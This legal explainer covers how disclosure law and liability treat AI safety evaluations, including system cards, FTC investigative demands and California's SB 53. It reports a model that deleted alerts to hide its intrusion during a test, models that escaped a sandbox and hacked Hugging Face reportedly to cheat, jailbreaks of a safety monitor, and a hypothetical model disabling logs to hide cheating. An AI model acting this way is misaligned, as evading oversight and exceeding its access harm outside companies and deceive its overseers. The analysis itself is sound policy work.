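# Mandatory Disclosure and Liability Standards for AI Safety Evaluations

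## Safety evaluations and the two ways law uses them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during training. Private testing firms and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them. Several developers publish some of their findings in a system card, a report on test results and safeguards released with the model.

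The law can use safety evaluation results in two ways. A legislature can create a disclosure duty, which requires information to be published or reported whether or not it shows that anyone broke a law. A court can also take the results as evidence under a liability standard, the test it uses to decide whether a company behaved unlawfully or must pay for harm. An alarming test result is usually not an admission of wrongdoing, though it is easy to mistake for one if the two uses are confused.

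### The record of an evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied a coding model the company released on 5 February 2026. This was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, so the card describes in some detail how the company tested for this capability.

The rawest part of the record is the transcript. Testers give the model a task and a set of tools, and log each attempt, which they call a run or a rollout. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model had to move through a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. On early attempts it set off too many, and the environment stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and finished the task. OpenAI closed that gap, later attempts failed, and the published table marks the scenario as a fail. A reader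 with only the score would conclude that the model could not do the task, and would miss that it had deleted the evidence of its own break-in, which the transcripts show.

Scores depend heavily on the counting rule. OpenAI's Cyber Range test has 15 scenarios, each a complete attack on an emulated network. The model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15, for a headline score of 80%, against 53% for its predecessor. The 80% is the share of scenarios the model solved at least once, though a juror could easily misread it as meaning that an attack works four times in five. On CVE-Bench, which tests finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI counted success on a single try and reported 90%. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical trouble with the rest.

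Then somebody has to decide what the scores mean. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework, its published account of which capabilities it tests for, where it sets its thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses one. Staff fix "indicative thresholds" in advance and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads that report and either finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for more research. The group does not have to follow the numbers mechanically, since the framework calls for a judgement on all the available evidence. (OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details here are those of version 2.)

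GPT-5.3-Codex passed the indicative thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level. It said it applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that possibility. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran the model on a separate suite of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. The "High" label was therefore a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and a lawyer who presented it as a finding of fact would be overstating it.

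Under its framework, OpenAI also compiles an internal Safeguards Report, which sets out how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The company documents the advisory group's decision and its reasons. Management can reject the group's recommendations, a board committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. These internal records are probably the most interesting ones for litigation, because they show who knew what and which options they turned down.

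The public sees the system card, which contains only what the developer chooses to include. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.3-Codex card as a summary of an internal report, some of which it withheld because attackers might find it useful. That reason is fair, but outsiders cannot check whether it justifies everything withheld. Other omissions are harder to justify. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that reports on chemical and biological tests frequently leave out basic details of method, and they propose a reporting standard. Their checklist includes the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

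System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and in the following weeks it rewrote parts of the alignment section, corrected a set of health-related scores that a misconfigured test had produced, and added appendices on other products. Anyone who relies on a card in a legal dispute therefore has to specify the date of the version they mean.

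### What the developer must tell, and what it did wrong

One passage of the GPT-5.3-Codex card shows how differently law can treat the same facts under its two uses of evaluations. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, tactics that produced forbidden output on every test prompt. OpenAI judged that these did not justify holding back the launch, given the kind of jailbreaks and the other layers of protection, and said it would fix them.

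Under a disclosure duty, the issue is whether the developer had to report the six jailbreaks and whether it did so truthfully, completely and on time. The analysis would be the same whether the jailbreaks were trivial or severe. Under a liability standard, a court would instead ask whether launching with six known jailbreaks was acceptable conduct and, if someone claims damages, whether the launch caused the injury.

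Disclosure duties are separate from liability for damages. A company that skips a report required by statute breaches its disclosure duty even if its model is harmless. Publishing every failure meets that duty, but the company may still owe damages.

Statutes can mix the two. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, with New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. SB 53 consists largely of duties to publish and report. The New York bill, as it stood in 2025, would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a rule about conduct. The forum classifies this clause as strict liability, which seems to be a mistake. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, but it is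 hard to call a risk unreasonable without looking at the developer's precautions. The governor could still negotiate changes to the bill then, so the clause does not show what the law taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires.

Developers have begun to organise their documents around this difference. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator checking whether the company has made the required public disclosures would start with the governance document, while a plaintiff investigating how the company decided to release a model would ask for the records kept under the Preparedness Framework.

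Developers also disclose information voluntarily. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It gave transparency as its reason for the disclosure. Publishing the conclusion was not an admission of a legal wrong.

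### Why most results are legally neutral

There is usually no legal case unless somebody has used a model's capability to do harm or has failed to do something the law required. An evaluation normally establishes neither, and the capability is not itself an offence.

A test score can be a poor measure of the harm a model could do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who is using the model and what they already have. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants,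 models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people could complete the multi-stage work. Newer models may do better, but someone who saw only the first result would badly overestimate how much the mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

Cyber capabilities are also useful to people defending networks. An attacker could use a model that finds flaws in web servers, but so could a security consultant hired by a server's owner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls many cyber capabilities inherently dual-use and expects firms to weigh the benefit to defenders when they set safeguards. A model that scores 80% on the Cyber Range could be a very good defensive product.

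Companies also set their own thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers disclose and listed Anthropic as assessing cyber risk without a formal threshold in its safety policy. The same test result could therefore cross a threshold at one company when another company has none. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly stated that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its highest, and released the model with stronger protections. Meeting the threshold triggered the company's own procedures but was not in itself a violation.

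Whether a company then does what it promised can matter legally, if some law holds it to the promise. This is tricky when the promise is badly worded. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI conceded that its framework could seem to require safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The company had meant to require them only where the model could also act on its own over long stretches, and it said it would rewrite the text.

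This neutrality has exceptions. A legislature can make releasing a sufficiently risky model unlawful in itself, as the 2025 version of the New York bill would have done. A test can also cause harm directly. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The logs of that evaluation record an actual intrusion into another company's systems, so arguments about the gap between capability and harm do not apply to them.

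### An invented example

Larkfield is a fictional frontier developer in California. Before it releases a new model, its staff test the model ten times on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it completes the attack three times. Larkfield had set its threshold at five completed attacks before the test, so staff record the result in an internal report and conclude that the model is below the threshold. A safety engineer then writes a memo proposing a stronger safeguard, which would require users to verify their identity before the model runs long unattended jobs on a network. Managers reject the proposal, and Larkfield releases the model with its existing safeguards. Nobody outside the company has seen the report or the memo, and nobody has linked the model to a real attack.

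The test's set-up is realistic enough, since the AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and has averaged ten runs for several recent models. But ten runs is a small sample, and a model with a 50% success rate would still score three or fewer in about 17% of such tests. Larkfield's model would also have passed under the rule for OpenAI's Cyber Range, which counts a single success as a pass. "Below threshold" is a correct result under Larkfield's rule, but it is rather weak evidence of what the model can do.

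The memo is the more awkward document for Larkfield because it shows that someone inside the company saw a way to lower the risk and managers rejected it. A plaintiff would want the memo even though the managers may have been right to reject the safeguard, which might have been expensive, useless, or a nuisance to thousands of honest customers.

### Who can get the report, and when

Before anyone has filed a lawsuit, the main way to compel disclosure is the investigative subpoena, an order from an agency or attorney general to produce information. Only the government can use it. California's attorney general might try to get the Larkfield report this way, but a business that merely suspected the model had helped a hacker could not.

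That business would have to sue before it could use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party, private or public, can compel the other to produce relevant information. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The information "need not be admissible in evidence to be discoverable", so the business could obtain a report that is inadmissible at trial. State courts have their own versions of the rule.

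Evidence is admissible if a judge allows it to count in deciding the case. Either side can offer the Larkfield report, at trial or at a hearing, and the other can object. The bar for relevance is low. *A Practical Guide to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, from NBI, a company that trains lawyers, explains that evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The judge can still exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Larkfield's lawyers would surely argue that the words "network attack" will frighten a jury out of proportion to three successes in a simulation.

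Privilege is a legal right to refuse to produce a communication or document even though it is relevant. Larkfield would hold the privilege for advice from its lawyers. It could use the privilege before trial, because the rules on privilege apply at every stage of a case under Rule 1101(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*). A company can also raise privilege against an investigative subpoena.

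Confidentiality protection limits who may see or use information after someone has handed it over. Larkfield could ask a court to restrict the report to the lawyers and experts in the case, or cite a statute that keeps an agency's files from the public. This protection is much weaker than privilege, because the opponent can still read the report.

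## When a government may demand information without alleging a violation

In the United States, a government agency can usually make a company hand over information without accusing it of breaking a law, or even suspecting that it has. A statute must authorize the demand, and the demand must be reasonably clear and relevant to what the statute lets the agency investigate. An agency with that authority could therefore demand the fictional Larkfield's test report.

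### How the courts came to allow it

The Supreme Court once gave investigators less latitude. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), it refused to help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtain a tobacco company's records. The Court wrote that "a ground must be laid" for such a demand. It objected that this demand was general and covered correspondence about business done entirely within one state. In those years, companies resisted investigators with the slogan "no fishing expeditions", and judges often accepted it.

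The U.S. Supreme Court moved away from this in the 1940s. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Secretary of Labor was investigating whether a government contractor had violated the Walsh-Healey Act, which sets labour standards for public contracts. She subpoenaed payroll records from plants that the contracts did not mention, and the company replied that the Act did not cover those plants. The Court held that a trial judge could not refuse to enforce the subpoena by first deciding whether the Act covered the plants, because Congress had left that question to the Secretary.

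*Endicott Johnson* keeps companies from stalling an investigation by first litigating whether the law covers them. Suppose an agency wants to know whether Larkfield used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer, and Larkfield says it did not. Larkfield would probably have to produce the records showing how much it used before a court would decide whether the law applies.

*Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) dealt with investigations that begin without any complaint. A Labor Department official subpoenaed records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether the federal wage-and-hour law covered them and whether they were breaking it. The publishers said he was fishing for evidence to base a charge on. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was the subpoenas' purpose and held that Congress had authorised it.

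The publishers also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. The Court answered that nobody had entered their offices. Because an order to produce papers is a search only by analogy, a judge need only find that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is lawful and that the documents are relevant. The Court acknowledged that investigations can be oppressive, and that officious examination can be so expensive that "it eats up men's substance". As a safeguard, a company may raise its objections in court before it complies.

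The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing and sales practices. A federal appeals court upheld the order with changes and told the companies to report on their compliance. The FTC accepted their reports, and nothing further happened for about four years. Then in September 1947 the FTC demanded much more detailed reports within thirty days, including a complete statement of each producer's prices and terms of sale since the start of 1944.

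Morton Salt and International Salt refused. They told the FTC that they were complying as before and doubted its power to ask again. The government sued to compel the reports and collect a penalty of $100 a day. Two lower courts sided with the companies.

The Supreme Court reversed. It conceded that the FTC had no evidence of a new violation and had "at most a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity" about whether the companies had reformed. It was even willing to assume that the FTC was on a fishing expedition. The justices reasoned that courts may not search for violations on their own because they exist to decide disputes that others bring to them. But an agency that Congress has told to enforce a law is more like a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

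The Court then gave the test that judges still use. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

The Court did not rest its reasoning on the fact that the salt producers were already under a court decree for past misconduct. It wrote that law-enforcing agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that corporations obey the law, even where the request comes from nothing more than "official curiosity". A frontier developer with no record of misconduct could still argue for a narrower reading, on the grounds that it deserves more trust than the salt producers did. Lower courts, however, have also read the test generously. In *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961), a trial judge had refused to enforce several parts of FTC subpoenas as too broad. The Eighth Circuit reversed in part, holding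 that breadth alone is no reason to refuse enforcement if the material is relevant.

Disputes over demands for AI evaluations will mostly be about the government's authority and the information's relevance, because even a large request can be definite. An example is a request for "all transcripts and reports from cyber tests of this model before release."

### Reporting laws

A legislature can write the demand into a statute. Every company the statute covers then has to report on a schedule or after a listed event, and the government does not have to single anyone out or explain why it wants the information. California's SB 53 works partly this way.

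To penalise a company for not disclosing information, the state has to show that the statute covers the company and that the company did not file what was required. The company can dispute either point or argue that the legislature had no power to pass the law. If the law makes the company publish the information, and not just send it to an agency, the company may also have a free-speech objection. Objections about relevance are much weaker against a disclosure statute than against a subpoena, because the legislature has already decided what is relevant.

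### Study orders under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC invoked against the salt companies, lets the Commission order corporations to file special reports or answer written questions. The Commission can ask about a corporation's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies and people. The section does not mention wrongdoing. The FTC mostly uses it to study an industry by sending similar questions to several companies at once.

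In January 2024, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, giving them 45 days to answer questions about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The FTC asked how the partnerships affected decisions about product releases and oversight, but its study was about competition, not safety tests (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*).

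In a newer set of orders, issued on 28 October 2026, the FTC required nine companies to report on how they use personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), most of the requests go back to January 2023, and the definition of "document" includes chats, employees' own devices and material on generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the FTC used the same definition in a study of dangerous-capability evaluations, it would cover an engineer's messages about a failed test and a conversation in which the engineer asked a chatbot to help write it up.

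The FTC must show only that section 6 covers the recipient and the subject, and that the order meets the *Morton Salt* test. In the 2026 study, recipients have to discuss the order with FTC staff within 14 days, and they can petition the Commission to limit or quash it. Courts may expect a company to try the agency first. In *Morton Salt*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether the FTC's order was excessive because Morton Salt and International Salt had never asked the agency to narrow it.

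A company that still refuses risks daily penalties while it waits for the government to sue. The salt companies complained that the government could let ruinous penalties build up without ever giving them a hearing. The Court did not decide what would happen in that case, but it was not prepared to say that courts would be powerless against such a tactic.

Even when the FTC calls its request a "study", it may use the answers for any of its duties, including enforcement. The salt companies argued that Congress meant section 6 reports only for general economic surveys, and the Court rejected this. If a developer candidly describes its testing in response to a study, that description could later be quoted against it.

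### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

An agency trying to find out whether particular conduct was unlawful normally uses an investigative subpoena. One common form is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers or testimony.

Here the agency often has to say more about what it wants. A Michigan Law Review note, *Antitrust Civil Process Act*, explains that when the Justice Department uses such a demand in an antitrust investigation, it must state the nature of the conduct constituting the alleged violation, cite the applicable law and describe the documents it wants. The FTC's statute has a similar requirement. This comes closer to an allegation than anything in section 6(b), but it describes the subject of the investigation without accusing the recipient, who may be a bystander with useful documents.

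A company that receives an FTC demand can negotiate with staff and petition the Commission. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue there that the demand fails the *Morton Salt* test. Arguing that it did nothing wrong is unlikely to succeed, because the agency is still trying to find out whether it did.

California's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, has a comparable power under state law. Government Code section 11180 and the sections after it let the head of a state department, including the attorney general as head of the Department of Justice, investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and issue subpoenas before filing any charge. If a company refuses, the attorney general can petition the superior court, California's trial court, which gives the company a chance to explain its refusal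 before ordering it to comply. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court adopted the grand-jury comparison from *Morton Salt* and found no constitutional objection to this system. Much like the FTC, the state must show that its inquiry is authorised, its demand is reasonably definite and the documents are relevant.

### Demands that lack a statute

The most effective objection is that no statute gives the agency the power it claims. The federal government's attempt to make AI developers report their safety tests was open to this objection.

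In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI. An executive order cannot by itself create a power to demand information from private companies, so the order relied on an existing power. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* describes how the order told the Commerce Department to collect information about powerful models and large computing clusters under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about the industries that national defence depends on. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would amend its regulations on industrial surveys.

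Under the proposal described in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), covered companies would have filed quarterly reports and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The reports would have covered testing as well as development and training, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The proposal would therefore have created a standing federal duty to disclose safety evaluations.

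It is doubtful that the Defense Production Act could support such a requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the information was vital for ensuring that AI systems are reliable, can withstand cyberattacks and carry limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries, all of which it tied to national defence. That argument is reasonable for models the military might buy or an enemy might steal, but weaker for recurring reports on a commercial product whose developer has no defence contract. The courts never had to decide the question. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule.

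A similar doubt applies to the announcement by President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately notify the government of safety incidents and fix them. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, calls this an industry-wide mandate but mentions no statute behind it. Without one, the government would struggle to punish a company that failed to report an incident. But few developers would want to test this while the FTC, whose chairman co-chairs the force, is investigating the industry.

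### Searches and self-incrimination

The Fourth Amendment restricts officials more when they want to inspect records on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and made it a crime to refuse. The Court held that a hotel must have a chance to get the demand reviewed by a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing. It did not require a hearing for every demand. Officers could serve a subpoena, and the hotel could comply or challenge it.

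A law that let inspectors enter a laboratory and copy its evaluation logs, with fines for refusing, would conflict with *Patel*. Legislators could fix this by providing for quick review by a judge before the laboratory must comply. They might instead rely on an exception for closely regulated industries, such as firearms and liquor, where officials can sometimes inspect without prior review. The Court refused to add hotels to the short list of such industries, and AI development looks like a poor candidate for now because few statutes regulated it until recently.

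Corporations cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. In *Oklahoma Press*, the U.S. Supreme Court connected this rule to the long history of government power to inspect corporations, which exist only because the law creates them. An officer also cannot withhold company records because they would incriminate him personally. A Larkfield manager who kept the memo about the rejected safeguard in a desk drawer would still have to produce it.

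A manager can refuse to answer questions if the answers might expose him to criminal prosecution, even though his employer has no such right. Consumer-protection cases usually carry a risk of civil rather than criminal liability, so most executives could not use this privilege to avoid questions about marketing or safeguards. An executive who had supervised a test in which a model broke into a real company's network might have a better claim to it.

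### Demands that burden speech or association

Companies usually can't challenge a state subpoena until the state asks a court to enforce it. In April 2026 the Supreme Court allowed an earlier challenge in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general was investigating whether First Choice, a religious group that counsels pregnant women against abortion, had misled its donors. He subpoenaed the donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and workplaces. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) explains that the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had thought the centre provided abortions.

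The Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could sue in federal court. The Court reasoned that issuing the subpoena had already injured the group, because the prospect of exposure would deter people from donating, and the First Amendment protects their freedom to associate with it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). First Choice did not have to wait for a state court to compel compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026).

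King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of subpoenas and civil investigative demands. It may be for some, but the decision was about getting into court, and Newsday (2026) rightly describes it as a procedural victory. A developer's test logs are also not much like a list of donors. To use *First Choice*, a developer would have to show that a demand currently burdens speech, association or another federal right, and the cost of collecting documents is not such a burden. The ruling would more naturally fit a non-profit that tests models and depends on private donors, if a state asked who funds it.

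### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the AI industry. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency had opened the investigation earlier in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR, an independent research group, to analyse incidents involving their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The incidents included models breaking into outside websites during tests.

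The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. Each is more than 50 pages long. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Citing the same person, Curi also reported that the FTC will send demands to outside AI organisations later.

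The request for marketing materials reveals much of the legal theory. The FTC has no general mandate over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. An internal evaluation therefore becomes relevant if, for example, a company told customers that its product was safe while its own tests suggested otherwise. A company could object that a break-in during an internal test harmed another business and deceived no consumer. The FTC could reply that the same safeguards protect the company's customers, and under *Morton Salt* that is probably enough to get the documents. The FTC has limited power to sue non-profits such as METR, but it can demand evidence from organisations that it could not sue.

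FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already made claims about fault, which the subpoenaed documents may or may not support. In September he suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also said that logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own.

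On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the FTC would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Anthropic filed to go public the same day and warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced a date for the testimony or any action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

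## What frontier AI laws make developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require every large frontier developer to routinely disclose some information about its safety evaluations, whereas a subpoena or study order binds only the companies an agency sends it to. The developer writes most of the disclosed information itself, usually as a summary, so these laws reveal much less than a well-targeted subpoena could.

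### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied much of its wording. *California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

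Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but they don't face the Act's civil penalty if they fail to do so.

Nearly everything in the Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

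- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. Expert-level help is enough for weapons, but an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help is outside the definition, however much damage it does, unless the model also escapes someone's control. SB 53 may therefore not require developers to disclose tests of how much a model speeds up a skilled hacker, even though many security teams would want to know the results.

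### The duties one by one

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. This duty applies even if nothing has ever gone wrong. However, a framework describes methods and contains no results, and the state sets no thresholds of its own. (A developer that fails to follow its framework can also face a penalty.)

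Test results appear in the transparency report, which is also public and required even when nothing has gone wrong. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card.

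The Act does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. A company that used none could comply by saying so, unless it had promised in its framework to use one. The disclosure might embarrass the company, which is presumably one purpose of the requirement.

Companies use some models heavily internally long before the public can try them. The Act requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, even if no incident has occurred. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

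A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too, although from 2027 the office must produce a yearly account of them with the names removed.

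A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk backs up all of these duties. It exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. An evaluation summary can mislead by omission. If a company tested two versions of a model and described only the reassuring run, the attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading even if every sentence in it was true.

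### What counts as an incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so an alarmingly high test score alone does not qualify as any of them. The three are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

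The remaining kind, which does not require an injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

This exclusion is sensible. Suppose Larkfield's staff test a model by giving it a fake opportunity to switch off its monitoring software and lie about it afterwards. If the model takes the opportunity, the test has worked. If the law treated every such result as an incident, the developers that test most would overwhelm the state with reports.

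But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of this kind. Suppose instead that Larkfield is running an ordinary coding test, and the model disables its own logs to hide that it has copied the answers. The test was designed to measure coding, so the exclusion should not apply. Larkfield would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act does not explain that phrase any further, so two careful companies could easily reach different conclusions.

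The developer also writes the test plan. If the plan lists "any attempt to evade oversight" among the behaviors being tested for, the developer has a much better argument that the exclusion applies. An investigator would therefore want the plan as it stood before the test began.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which models in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, shows how hard SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is to apply. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation, and that they had worked together through messaging boards without humans. A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exclusion looks like a weak defence. OpenAI could better argue that a model leaving its test environment through a software flaw has beaten a control but has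 not necessarily deceived anyone. The harm-based categories would not apply either, unless the break-in hurt people or did enormous damage. An AI system could therefore hack an outside company without causing a critical safety incident.

The exclusion applies only to incident reports. If Larkfield ran the fake-monitoring test as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework and then released the model, it would still have to summarise the result in its transparency report.

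### What stays inside the company

If Larkfield is big enough to count as a large frontier developer and ran its simulated network attack as part of such an assessment, its transparency report has to summarise the assessment and the result. A statement that the model stayed below the company's threshold would probably be enough. The Act does not require the transcripts, the number of attempts or the model's success rate of three in ten. It also does not require most of the details on the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues.

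The Act's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act makes reporting mandatory but lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds and decide how much to put in a summary, so two reports on similar models may be almost impossible to compare.

Companies can easily leave out abandoned tests. An engineer's exploratory run is not an assessment under the framework, and a company could say the same of a test it stopped halfway because the software broke. Larkfield would also owe no transparency report on a model it shelved because the test results were frightening, since it never deployed the model. Giving the model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment either. If Larkfield's staff used the model in their own work, the state might get a confidential summary of the risk, but Larkfield would not have to publish anything.

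None of these laws requires developers to disclose internal dissent, such as the Larkfield engineer's memo about identity checks or the managers' reasons for rejecting it. SB 53 does protect some employees who speak up. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. An argument over one rejected safeguard would rarely meet the standard for protection, so the memo would probably stay in Larkfield's files until someone obtained it with a subpoena or in discovery.

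### New York and Illinois

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but in March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced its text with one modelled closely on SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It is now mainly a disclosure law, although it also makes developers follow their own frameworks.

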